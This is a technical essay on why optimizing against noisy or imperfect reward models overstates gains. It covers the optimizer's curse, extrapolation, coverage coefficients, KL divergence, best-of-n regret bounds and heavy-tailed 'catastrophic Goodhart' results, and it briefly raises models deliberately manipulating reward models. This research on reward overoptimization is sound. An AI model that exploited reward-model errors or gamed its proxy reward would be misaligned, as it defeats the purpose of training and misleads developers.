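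Picking the highest estimate can also lead to a worse choice than necessary when the estimates differ in reliability. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on one box is exact and reads 50. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them reads 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so picking the box with the highest label yields five fewer coins than picking the one with the exact label. Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior before choosing, which pulls unreliable estimates down further than reliable ones.

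*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model proposes four rewrites, and a program scores them on a fixed set of selection questions. The program keeps the best rewrite if it beats the current instruction. The researchers also scored the instructions on 600 held-out questions from the same task, so a gap between the two scores can't be due to a new kind of question. For rewrites accepted in the first round, the gain on the selection questions exceeded the gain on the held-out questions by an average of 9.1 percentage points with 16 selection questions, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. A normal model like the one above, adjusted for the acceptance rule, gave 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. The agreement holds only on average. On one task with 16 selection questions, the gain was overstated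 by 12.9 points, while the normal model gave 7.0.

Accepting a rewrite only if it appears to help is also a form of selection, and it biases the measured effect even when there is only one candidate. Hu and Tang consider a rewrite that lowers accuracy by one standard error of the measurement. Its measured effect is unbiased over all attempts, but among the accepted attempts it is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average.

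### Movement to new inputs

The simple machine can show the other effect without any noise. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan put no price on effort, so the figures below are a new calculation from their curve. Let each unit of work earn 1 and each unit of effort cost 0.4. The true net gain is

$$\frac{0.65\,x}{1+x/20} - 0.4\,x .$$

It peaks at 0.60 at an effort of 5.5 and becomes negative above 12.5. Suppose the operator relies on the straight line fitted to unlimited data at efforts from 0 to 4. That line has a slope of 0.566 and is off by less than 0.10 in that range.

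On this line, each unit of effort adds 0.566 and subtracts 0.4, so the predicted net gain rises by 0.166 per unit indefinitely. An operator who maximizes it will always choose the greatest effort allowed, so the result depends entirely on that limit.

| Greatest effort allowed | Predicted net gain | Actual net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.66 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 3.32 | −1.50 |
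| 40 | 6.64 | −7.33 |

With a limit of 4, the operator stays within the data and gets 94 per cent of the best possible gain. With a limit of 20, she expects to gain 3.32 but loses 1.50, even though the line and its fit to the data are the same. In the example with 100 responses, a wider search still improved the true result, but here it makes the result worse once the limit passes 5.5.

Maximizing a model can select an input with a large error even within the range of the data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, construct a case in which the observations cover the whole range evenly. The true outcome rises in a straight line from zero to a peak near the right-hand end, then drops back to zero at the end. If the range runs from 0 to 1 and a peak of height 1 lies at 0.99, a line fitted through the origin has a mean squared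 error of about 0.003. Its maximum is at 1, where it predicts 0.995 and the true outcome is 0. The line is badly wrong only in the last hundredth of the range, which hardly affects its average accuracy, but maximizing it always selects an input there.

Another example shows that a model can have the right form and still mislead. Officials assign refugees to city A or city B, and a refugee's outcome is $bx$ plus noise, where $x$ is a personal characteristic that averages zero and $b$ is positive. The city makes no difference. In the past, officials sent almost everyone to B, so the data can't show whether $x$ helps everywhere or only in B. The analysts use ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients and here attributes $bx/2$ to everyone and another $bx/2$ to people in B. These add up to the correct $bx$ for people in B, so the model predicts well on the historical data. For people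 in A it predicts only $bx/2$, which is too high when $x$ is negative. A policy that maximizes predicted outcomes therefore sends everyone with negative $x$ to A. The model predicts that this will raise the average outcome by about $0.2b$, but the true improvement is zero.

The data determine only the sum of the two parts, as with the simple machine's efficiency and discrepancy. The sum is enough to predict outcomes under the old conditions, but changing the conditions to get a better outcome also requires knowing each part.

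New data of the same kind can correct an overestimate caused by noise, but not one caused by a model's behaviour at new inputs. If the reward model could score the winner among the 100 responses again with an independent error, the new score would average 1.77, the response's true value. But a line refitted to fresh observations of the machine at efforts up to 4 would have the same slope and predict the same gain of 3.32 at an effort of 20. To discover the loss, someone has to run the machine near 20 or know something about friction there. Bastani and colleagues also reject a common safeguard, in which analysts fit one model to choose a policy and another, on separate data, to evaluate it, because both models can share an error.

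Their survey suggests that such evaluations are common. They found 55 papers in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that fitted a model, optimized a decision with it and reported an improvement. All but two calculated the improvement from a model, and 35 used the same model they had used to optimize the decision. In 25 papers, the defence was that the model predicted accurately.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated a refugee programme in which no assignment of people to cities could do better than a random one. The standard method still estimated employment gains of around 60 per cent, which is within the range of 22 to 75 per cent reported in published studies of real programmes. The method can therefore estimate gains of this size when there are none, but this doesn't show that the published gains are false. According to Bastani and colleagues, one of the teams behind those studies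 has since begun to estimate its gains without relying on a model, and the preliminary results look promising.

### How far a small error moves the optimum

The straight line is an extreme case because its predicted gain never peaks. Often both the true objective and the fitted one have a smooth peak, and a short calculation shows how much true value is lost when the fitted objective has a small error. Let $f$ now stand for the whole objective, with any price included, and let $x_0$ be its maximum, away from the limits of the search. The slope of $f$ is zero there, so the slope of the fitted objective $\hat f = f + e$ at $x_0$ is the slope of the error, $e'(x_0)$. If this is positive, $\hat f$ is still rising at the true optimum and peaks at a somewhat larger $x$.

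How much further depends on how sharply $\hat f$ bends. Write $\hat h = -\hat f''(x_0)$ for its curvature and $h = -f''(x_0)$ for that of the true objective. The slope of $\hat f$ falls by about $\hat h$ per unit of $x$, so it reaches zero at a point $\hat x$ for which

$$\hat x - x_0 \approx \frac{e'(x_0)}{\hat h}, \qquad f(x_0) - f(\hat x) \approx \tfrac12\, h\,(\hat x - x_0)^2 \approx \frac{e'(x_0)^2}{2h} .$$

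The last step assumes that the two curvatures are nearly equal. With several inputs, the slope of the error becomes its gradient $g$ at $x_0$, and the curvature becomes the Hessian $H$ of $-f$, the matrix of its second derivatives. The shift is then about $H^{-1}g$ and the loss about $\tfrac12\, g^{\top}H^{-1}g$.

Hart and van Bloemen Waanders (2022), in *Hyper-differential sensitivity analysis with respect to model discrepancy*, derive a formula for the corresponding shift in engineering simulators. They minimize an objective that must have continuous second derivatives and a positive definite Hessian at the optimum, so that it curves upwards in every direction there. After optimizing a design on a simulator that needs little compute, they estimate the simulator's discrepancy from a few runs of a more accurate one and use the formula to adjust the design.

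We can check the formula numerically with the parabola $0.65x - 0.0271x^2$, which closely follows the simple machine up to an effort of 4. At a price of 0.4, the slope of the parabola's error at the true optimum is $-0.048$ and the parabola's curvature is 0.054, so the formula puts the chosen effort at 4.6, 0.88 below the true optimum. The true curvature is 0.031, so the estimated loss is 0.012. The exact loss is 0.013, or 2 per cent of the attainable gain, even though the chosen effort is slightly outside the data.

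The loss is proportional to the square of the error's slope, so halving the slope cuts the loss to a quarter. A constant error has no slope and causes no loss, but only if it is constant in the objective itself. Suppose an operator needs exactly 2 units of work and the simulator overpredicts work by a constant 0.1. Her objective is the distance from that target, so the error in the objective is not constant and she will set the wrong effort. Hart and van Bloemen Waanders's formula accounts for this by including the effect of a constant discrepancy on the objective.

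Dividing by the curvature makes flat directions sensitive to small errors. Suppose the error has a slope of 0.01. With a curvature of 1, the optimum moves by 0.01 and the loss is 0.00005. With a curvature of 0.001, it moves by 10 and the loss is 0.05, a thousand times as much. The true loss may be even larger, because the formula assumes roughly constant curvature over the whole distance, and a shift of 10 may carry the search into a region where neither the model nor the formula is reliable. The fitted straight line has zero curvature, so its slope never reaches zero and the search runs to the limit.

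Noise in the data also tilts the fitted objective. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, study decisions that minimize the average cost over $n$ observations. On those same observations, the chosen decision looks cheaper than it really is. Without constraints on the decision, the difference averages about

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(H^{-1}J\right),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the expected cost at the optimum, $J$ is the covariance matrix of a single observation's cost gradient there, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The expression is the average of $g^{\top}H^{-1}g$ when $g$ comes from sampling noise. Half of it is the real loss from a worse decision. The other half arises because the minimum on the sample is lower, on average, than the true minimum. If all $d$ directions have curvature $h$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$,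 the total is $d\sigma^2/(hn)$, so twice as many adjustable directions double the overstatement and twice as much data halve it. An error from the wrong model structure, such as the line's missing friction, remains however large $n$ becomes.

### Which errors matter for each use

Someone who predicts at an input $x$ is affected only by the error $e(x)$ there. Someone who optimizes is affected by how the error differs between inputs. The search will prefer $x$ to the true optimum $x_0$ exactly when

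$$e(x) - e(x_0) > f(x_0) - f(x),$$

that is, when the model's extra optimism about $x$ exceeds the true advantage of $x_0$. The loss from optimizing can therefore never be larger than $e(\hat x) - e(x_0)$. For the straight line, the error is 0.31 at the true optimum and 4.82 at an effort of 20. The difference of 4.51 easily outweighs the true drop in net gain, which is 2.10.

The sign of the error matters as much as its size. At an effort of 20, the machine does 6.5 units of work. The line predicts 11.3 and the parabola 2.2, so they are about equally bad at predicting the work there. But the parabola's prediction is too low, so an operator who maximizes it never chooses an effort near 20. If she can choose any effort up to 20, she loses 0.01 by using the parabola and 2.10 by using the line.

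Large optimistic errors can also be too rare for an ordinary accuracy test to find. Suppose true rewards are standard normal and a reward model scores responses exactly, except that a random one in 1,000 gets a score 10 too high. The average error is 0.01, and a test on 500 random responses has a 61 per cent chance of including none of the overscored ones. Best-of-1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of drawing at least one, and will then almost certainly select an overscored response. Its true reward will be close to that of a random response, while an exact model would have selected one worth about 3.24. If the rare errors were 10 too low instead, the model would be just as accurate on average, but best-of-1,000 would almost always select the same response as an exact model.

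## How far does optimization move a policy from its data, and how much error does that permit?

A developer who tests a reward model on fresh responses from the base policy learns how wrong its scores are on average under that policy. A common measure is the mean squared error. For a given prompt it is

$$\varepsilon^2 = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e(y)^2 ,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base policy and $e(y)$ is proxy reward minus true reward. Its square root $\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square error, has the same units as the reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, point out that training on responses from the base policy already works to reduce this quantity. Optimization then replaces $\pi_0$ with a new policy $\pi$, and the developer needs to know the average error under $\pi$. The error under the base policy sets a limit on it, but the limit loosens as the new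 policy concentrates on responses that used to be rare.

### A limit on the error after optimization

Let $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ be the probability ratio between the two policies. The mean error under the new policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,e(y) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,w(y)\,e(y) .$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Applied here, it gives

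$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] \le \sqrt{\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,w(y)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e(y)^2} = \sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \sum_y \pi(y)\,w(y) .$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ is the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the new policy's outputs. It equals 1 when the policies are identical and is larger otherwise. If the new policy never produces outputs that held nine tenths of the base policy's probability, and makes every other output ten times as likely, $C$ is 10.

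The reward model that overscored one response in 1,000 by 10 points comes close to this limit. Its mean squared error is $100/1{,}000 = 0.1$. The coverage coefficient of best-of-1,000 is about 500, so the inequality permits a mean error of up to $\sqrt{500 \times 0.1}$, or about 7.1. The actual mean error is about 6.3, because best-of-1,000 selects an overscored response 63 per cent of the time. The calculation requires the true mean squared error, but a test on 500 responses that happened to include none of the overscored ones would estimate it as zero.

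Subtracting the average error gives a version of the inequality that ignores any constant error, which is harmless in optimization:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e] \le \sqrt{(C-1)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(e)} .$$

### Best-of-n

With continuous scores, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at rank $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$, the density used earlier to calculate its KL divergence. For $n = 100$, the responses in the lowest 95 per cent become less likely than before, and the ratio climbs to 100 at the very top. The coverage coefficient is

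$$C = \int_0^1 \left(n u^{n-1}\right)^2 du = \frac{n^2}{2n-1} .$$

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) lists the equivalent formula for the chi-squared divergence, $C - 1$. The table applies it to a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1.

| Draws | KL divergence (nats) | Coverage coefficient | Largest possible mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
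| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.33 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 8.3 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 50 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 500 | 2.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 30,000 | 17.3 |

Drawing ten times as many samples adds about 2.3 nats of KL divergence but multiplies the permitted error by about 3.2. If scores and true rewards both lie between 0 and 1, the error cannot exceed 1, so the inequality no longer constrains it once $n$ passes about 200.

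The mean error reaches the limit at $n = 100$ only if each response's error is proportional to its probability ratio, which makes the error $1.41u^{99}$. The reward model then overrates the top response by 1.41 but one at the 95th percentile by less than 0.01, and its average error over the base policy is only 0.014. Other error patterns produce a much smaller mean error after optimization. If the error is never above 0.1 for any response, no policy can have a mean error above 0.1. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards and errors, the best of 100 was overrated by 1.77 on average, while the inequality permits 7.09.

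Best-of-n moves the policy less when responses tie in score. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyzes pass/fail scores. If a share $s$ of the base policy's responses pass and best-of-n chooses at random among those that do, the coverage coefficient levels off at $1/s$. When a tenth of responses pass, the coefficient is 9.9 after 50 draws and never exceeds 10, whereas with continuous scores it is 25 after 50 draws and 500 after 1,000.

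The probability ratio can't exceed $n$, however the responses are scored. Best-of-n can only return a response it has drawn, and the probability that $n$ draws include a particular response is at most $n$ times the probability of getting it in one draw. The coverage coefficient is an average of these ratios, so it can't exceed $n$ either.

### The same coefficient in prediction

If the inputs come from the same distribution as the fitting data, $C$ is 1 and the mean error can't exceed the root-mean-square error. But many predictions concern a narrower range. Suppose the observations of the simple machine are spread evenly over efforts from 0 to 4, and an engineer needs predictions only for a slice one fiftieth as wide. Then $C$ is 50, almost the same as for best-of-100, and a root-mean-square error of 0.1 again allows a mean error as large as 0.71.

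It will rarely be that large, because she didn't choose the slice for its error. If we divide the range into 50 equal slices, the square of a slice's mean error averages at most 0.01 across them. A slice picked without regard to error therefore typically has a mean error of about 0.1 or less. One slice could have a mean error of 0.71, but only if the other 49 had a mean error of zero. A search for the highest prediction is likely to end up in that slice if its error is positive. The coverage coefficient limits the error in both uses, but optimization is much more likely to bring it close to the limit.

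### What Huang and colleagues prove

Best-of-n is a crude method, so a better algorithm might avoid some of this error. Huang and colleagues prove that every algorithm faces a limit. They allow an algorithm to sample from the base policy as often as it likes and to look up the score and base probability of each sample. Its regret is the amount by which its average true reward falls short of a comparison policy's. For any value $C^*$ between 16 and the largest coverage coefficient possible, they construct a case in which the comparison policy's coefficient is at most $C^*$ and

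$$\text{regret} \ge \tfrac14 \sqrt{C^*\,\varepsilon^2} .$$

With $C^* = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the regret is at least 0.18, however much computation the algorithm uses.

The proof takes a reward model that scores every response 0, so the scores give no guidance. If the algorithm stays close to the base policy, the true reward may favour responses that it neglected. If it moves far away, the true reward may be low for exactly the responses that it made more likely, and the base policy would have done better. Both versions of the true reward are within $\varepsilon$ of the scores in root mean square, so an algorithm that sees only the scores can't tell which one holds. (Some true rewards in this proof are negative, although the paper elsewhere assumes a range from 0 to a maximum. Adding a constant to scores and rewards removes the conflict if the range is wide enough.)

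For best-of-n they also prove a guarantee. If the largest possible reward is $R$, and $n$ is large enough compared with $C^*$, then up to a constant factor

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \frac{R\,C^* \log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2} .$$

The fraction reflects the risk that none of the $n$ draws is as good as the comparison policy's responses, and it shrinks with more draws. The square root is the Cauchy–Schwarz limit with $n$ in place of the coverage coefficient, so it grows with $n$. $C^*$ measures how rare the good responses are under the base policy. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) makes the related point that best-of-$n$ can succeed only if the pretrained model gives good responses enough probability, and that the usual pretraining loss can be a poor guide to whether it does.

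At the best choice of $n$, the guaranteed regret is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Reducing the root-mean-square error by a factor of 8 therefore lowers the guaranteed regret by a factor of only about 4, while the lower bound on regret for any algorithm falls by a factor of 8. Huang and colleagues show that no choice of $n$ closes this gap in the worst case, but their own algorithm closes it by penalizing the coverage coefficient. Best-of-n nearly closes it when the comparison policy's largest probability ratio is not much above the average one.

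Their simplest example of harm from a large $n$ has three possible responses. For $n = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a good response that the base policy produces a tenth of the time, the construction gives these values:

| Response | Base probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 0.78 |
| Overrated | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |

The good response and the overrated response each contribute 0.005 to the mean squared error, for a total of 0.01. The following averages are for the same reward model with different numbers of draws.

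| Draws | Chance of returning the overrated response | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 14% | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The first few dozen draws usually include the good response. Further draws mainly raise the chance of including the overrated one, which the reward model scores higher.

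The theorem constructs a different example for each $n$, with an overrated response that the base policy produces once in $2n$ draws. It shows that a small mean squared error can't guarantee safety at large $n$, but many reward models may still do well at large $n$. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with 8,192 draws per question, the coverage coefficient could be as high as about 4,100. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, fell by 5.6 per cent relative to the base policy with the smallest reward model and rose by 13.1 per cent with the largest. For one problem, they plotted the scores of many responses from another language model. The largest reward model gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so there was no overrated answer at the top for a longer search to select.

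### Why KL divergence can give a different answer

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the coverage coefficient averages the ratio itself. The logarithm makes very large ratios count for much less. Suppose training moves 1 per cent of a policy's probability to a response that the base policy produces once in a billion samples. Its ratio is 10 million, but the KL divergence is only

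$$0.01 \log(10^7) + 0.99 \log(0.99) \approx 0.15 \text{ nats},$$

less than for best-of-2. The coverage coefficient is about 100,000, compared with 1.33 for best-of-2. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the inequality would permit a mean error of 32.

For an error that large, the reward model must score the rare response about 3,200 too high. If scores and true rewards both lie between 0 and 1, moving 1 per cent of the probability can raise the mean error by at most 0.011. The small KL divergence is then the better guide. But as Mroueh notes, most reward models have no fixed maximum score, because their last layer can output any number.

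A low coverage coefficient does force the KL divergence to be low. *Local Glivenko-Cantelli* (2022) cites the inequality, which follows from the fact that an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \le \log C .$$

A KL divergence of 3.6 nats therefore implies a coverage coefficient of at least 37. Best-of-100 has 50, not far above the minimum. In the other direction, KL divergence limits coverage only if the largest probability ratio, $W$, is known. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) uses the bound

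$$C - 1 \le \frac{(W-1)^2}{W\log W - W + 1}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) .$$

Each nat can add at most 27 to the coefficient when the largest ratio is 100, and about 660,000 when it is 10 million.

Best-of-n keeps the ratio below $n$, but a KL penalty sets no such limit. The exact solution weights each response by $e^{r/\tau}$, so if scores range from 0 to $R$, the ratio for a rare, high-scoring response can be close to $e^{R/\tau}$. Gao and colleagues warn for similar reasons against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods. A very small, targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour while adding little KL divergence, and a change unrelated to the reward can increase KL divergence without changing the proxy or gold reward.

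In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that overoptimization happens at least partly because algorithms use the data badly, rather than solely because the data contain too little information. They argue that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting the reward model's errors on poorly covered responses. Adding a chi-squared penalty gives a guarantee that depends on the coverage coefficient of the policy one hopes to match, whereas the usual guarantees without a suitable penalty depend on the largest coefficient among all the policies the algorithm could choose.

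### Rare and impossible inputs

Every response that best-of-n returns is a draw from the base policy, which in the standard setting also produced the responses that people compared. So best-of-n does not literally push a policy "far outside the training data", as people sometimes say optimization does. If a response has a base probability of one in a million, best-of-100 returns it with a probability of at most one in 10,000.

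Reinforcement learning can make the same response common. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If training makes each token in a 200-token response 10 per cent more likely, the whole response becomes about 190 million times as likely ($1.1^{200}$). Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as searching "very locally" around the initial policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

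A KL penalty may not prevent this. Suppose the one-in-a-million response scores 1 and all others score 0. The exact optimal policy produces it about 2 per cent of the time with $\tau = 0.1$ and 99.8 per cent of the time with $\tau = 0.05$. Best-of-n would need about 6 million draws to return it 99.8 per cent of the time. A few thousand labelled responses would almost certainly not include it, so its score depends entirely on how the reward model generalizes from other responses.

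Still, the response was possible under the base policy. Huang and colleagues (2024) assume that the base policy gives every response some probability, which keeps the ratio of the new policy's probability to the base policy's finite. If a new policy produces a response that the base policy never could, the coverage coefficient is infinite, and the error on the original data places no limit on the error under the new policy.

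The coverage coefficient takes no account of similarity between inputs, so a model can be accurate even on inputs that are rare or absent in the data. Extrapolation with a simulator is an example. If all observations of the simple machine come from efforts up to 4, an effort of 6 has probability zero under the data distribution. In that sense, a prediction at 6 is further outside the data than anything best-of-60,000 could return. Yet the fitted line is off by only 0.40 units of work there, because both the line and the real curve change gradually. Similarly, a lightly reworded version of a common response may be extremely rare under the base policy, and a reward model may score it just as accurately as the original.

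## Which errors make the true reward fall, and which only slow its rise?

An optimized policy can be better than the base policy even if the reward model's average error on its responses is large. The winner among 100 responses was overrated but still better than a random one. In the example with three possible responses, however, a long search ended with a true reward close to zero. Whether more optimization lowers the true reward depends on how often large errors occur and how they relate to the true reward.

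### Four Goodhart effects and their counterparts in calibration

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimizing a proxy can destroy its relationship to the goal.

In the regressional effect, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the noise in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller people may be better players on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. The optimizer's curse is the same effect in estimates. Measurement noise is the counterpart in calibration. An analyst who picks the shortest of many measured fall times from the same height will probably pick one with a large negative error.

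In the extremal effect, a search for extreme proxy values leads to conditions where the old relationship no longer holds, either because the learned relationship was too simple or because the system itself changes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model that has learned that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. The counterpart in calibration is a discrepancy that grows outside the range of the data, as the effect of friction does in the simple machine. Extrapolation can expose this discrepancy without any search.

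The causal effect occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A teacher who alters a pupil's grade raises the score without teaching the pupil anything. Informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer adds no information. The counterpart in calibration is a parameter confounded with the discrepancy. In the falling-ball example, the low fitted gravity does little harm to corrected predictions while the ball falls through air. If an engineer pumps out the air, the fitted formula overestimates the time to fall 2.25 metres by about 0.1 seconds, and the correction learned in air no longer applies.

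In the adversarial effect, another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. Manheim and Garrabrant cautiously repeat a story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and that people bred cobras to collect the reward. Calibration usually has no such effect, because a falling ball doesn't respond to the formula's prediction. A traffic simulator could be an exception, since drivers may change their routes after seeing its forecast. Best-of-n isn't adversarial, because it only selects among existing responses. In 2022, Gao and colleagues judged their own models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

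### Normal error slows progress without reversing it

Let $v$ be the true reward, $e$ an independent error and $s = v + e$ the proxy reward. If $v$ and $e$ are normally distributed, the expected true reward of a response with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[v] + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}\,\bigl(s - \mathbb{E}[v] - \mathbb{E}[e]\bigr).$$

The fraction is the covariance of $v$ and $s$ divided by the variance of $s$, which is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of $v$ from $s$. For normal variables, no curve predicts better than this line. Gao and colleagues prove the formula and show that it holds approximately for other errors confined to a narrow range.

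The slope is always above 0, so expected true reward rises with proxy reward. If the error has twice the standard deviation of the true reward, the slope is 1/5, and 10 more points of proxy reward bring 2 more points of true reward on average. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, so either their reward models' errors broke these assumptions or another Goodhart effect was involved. They expect the extremal effect was mainly responsible.

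Correlation between normal errors and true rewards wouldn't explain a rise followed by a fall, because the relationship would still be a straight line. If the errors and true rewards have covariance $c$, the slope becomes $(\sigma_v^2 + c)/(\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2+2c)$. When $c$ is below $-\sigma_v^2$, the slope is negative and optimization lowers the true reward from the start.

Independent errors can cause a temporary fall if they aren't normal. Take again the reward model that is exact except that a random one in 1,000 responses gets a score 10 too high. These are the average true rewards for best-of-n:

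| Draws | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2 |

A few thousand draws usually contain only a few overscored responses, and one of them gets the highest score even if it is mediocre. A million draws contain about 1,000 overscored responses, and the best of those is very good. The true reward is guaranteed to rise steadily if the error is independent of it and the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for the normal distribution. A higher score then always makes higher true rewards relatively more likely.

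### Heavy-tailed error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds that the outcome in the limit of strong optimization depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability $\bar F(t)$ of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$, and light-tailed otherwise. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while power laws are heavy-tailed.

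They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To construct one, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of responses that score above it to $c/t$, keeping their relative frequencies unchanged. Since each of these responses scores more than $t$, the average score rises by roughly $c$ or more. The KL divergence is approximately

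$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)} \;\le\; \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)} \qquad (t > c).$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises. With an exponential tail, the logarithm equals $t$, and the divergence approaches $c$.

The table uses $c = 10$ and compares a power law, $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$, with an exponential tail, $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$. The average score rises by about 15 in every power-law case and by about 10 in every exponential case.

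| Threshold | Share of responses above it after the change | KL divergence, power law (nats) | KL divergence, exponential (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

For the exponential tail, the lowest KL divergence at which any policy reaches the same gain is 7.6 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that a light-tailed quantity can rise only by a limited amount at a given KL divergence, and hardly at all when the divergence is close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore have an enormous proxy reward while its true reward is almost the same as the base policy's. This result doesn't require the error and the true reward to be independent.

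The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the proxy reward and the divergence would more likely both grow, and the true reward might grow too. They consider failure more likely when developers hold the KL divergence to a fixed target. Limiting the coverage coefficient would be more effective. The power-law error above has a variance of 0.75, so by the inequality from the previous section, a policy needs a coefficient of at least 300 to raise its average error by 15.

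Kwa and colleagues show that the true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that the true reward has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it. The best-of-n results in the table are consistent with this, since the true reward eventually recovers, but they also show that the theorem is of little use for predicting the true reward at a realistic number of draws.

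They find the same division when they keep only responses that score above a threshold and then raise the threshold. Suppose true rewards are standard normal. If the error is independent and also standard normal, a response with a score of 10 has an expected true reward of 5. If the error instead follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, the expected true reward at a high score $s$ is about $4/s$, or 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.04 at 100, because nearly all of such a score is error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds a negative correlation between proxy and goal among the top scores when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

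### Tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed, but the result for its scores on 30,000 random token strings was ambiguous. The Pythia-based model's scores for random token strings were also approximately normal.

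Samples of this size contain little information about responses rarer than one in tens of thousands, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling scores highly. A policy that gave the highest-scoring string from this search 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaved like Llama, would differ from Llama by 13.35 nats, more than best-of-60,000 does, but its average proxy reward would rise by only about 0.026. The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors. A light-tailed proxy reward also doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed, although Kwa and colleagues consider the exceptions unusual.

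If these models are typical, heavy tails don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward, for instance because the features that earn undeserved points also make responses worse. They add that Gao and colleagues' reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones. The example with rare overscored responses suggests that independent, light-tailed errors could also have caused a temporary fall.

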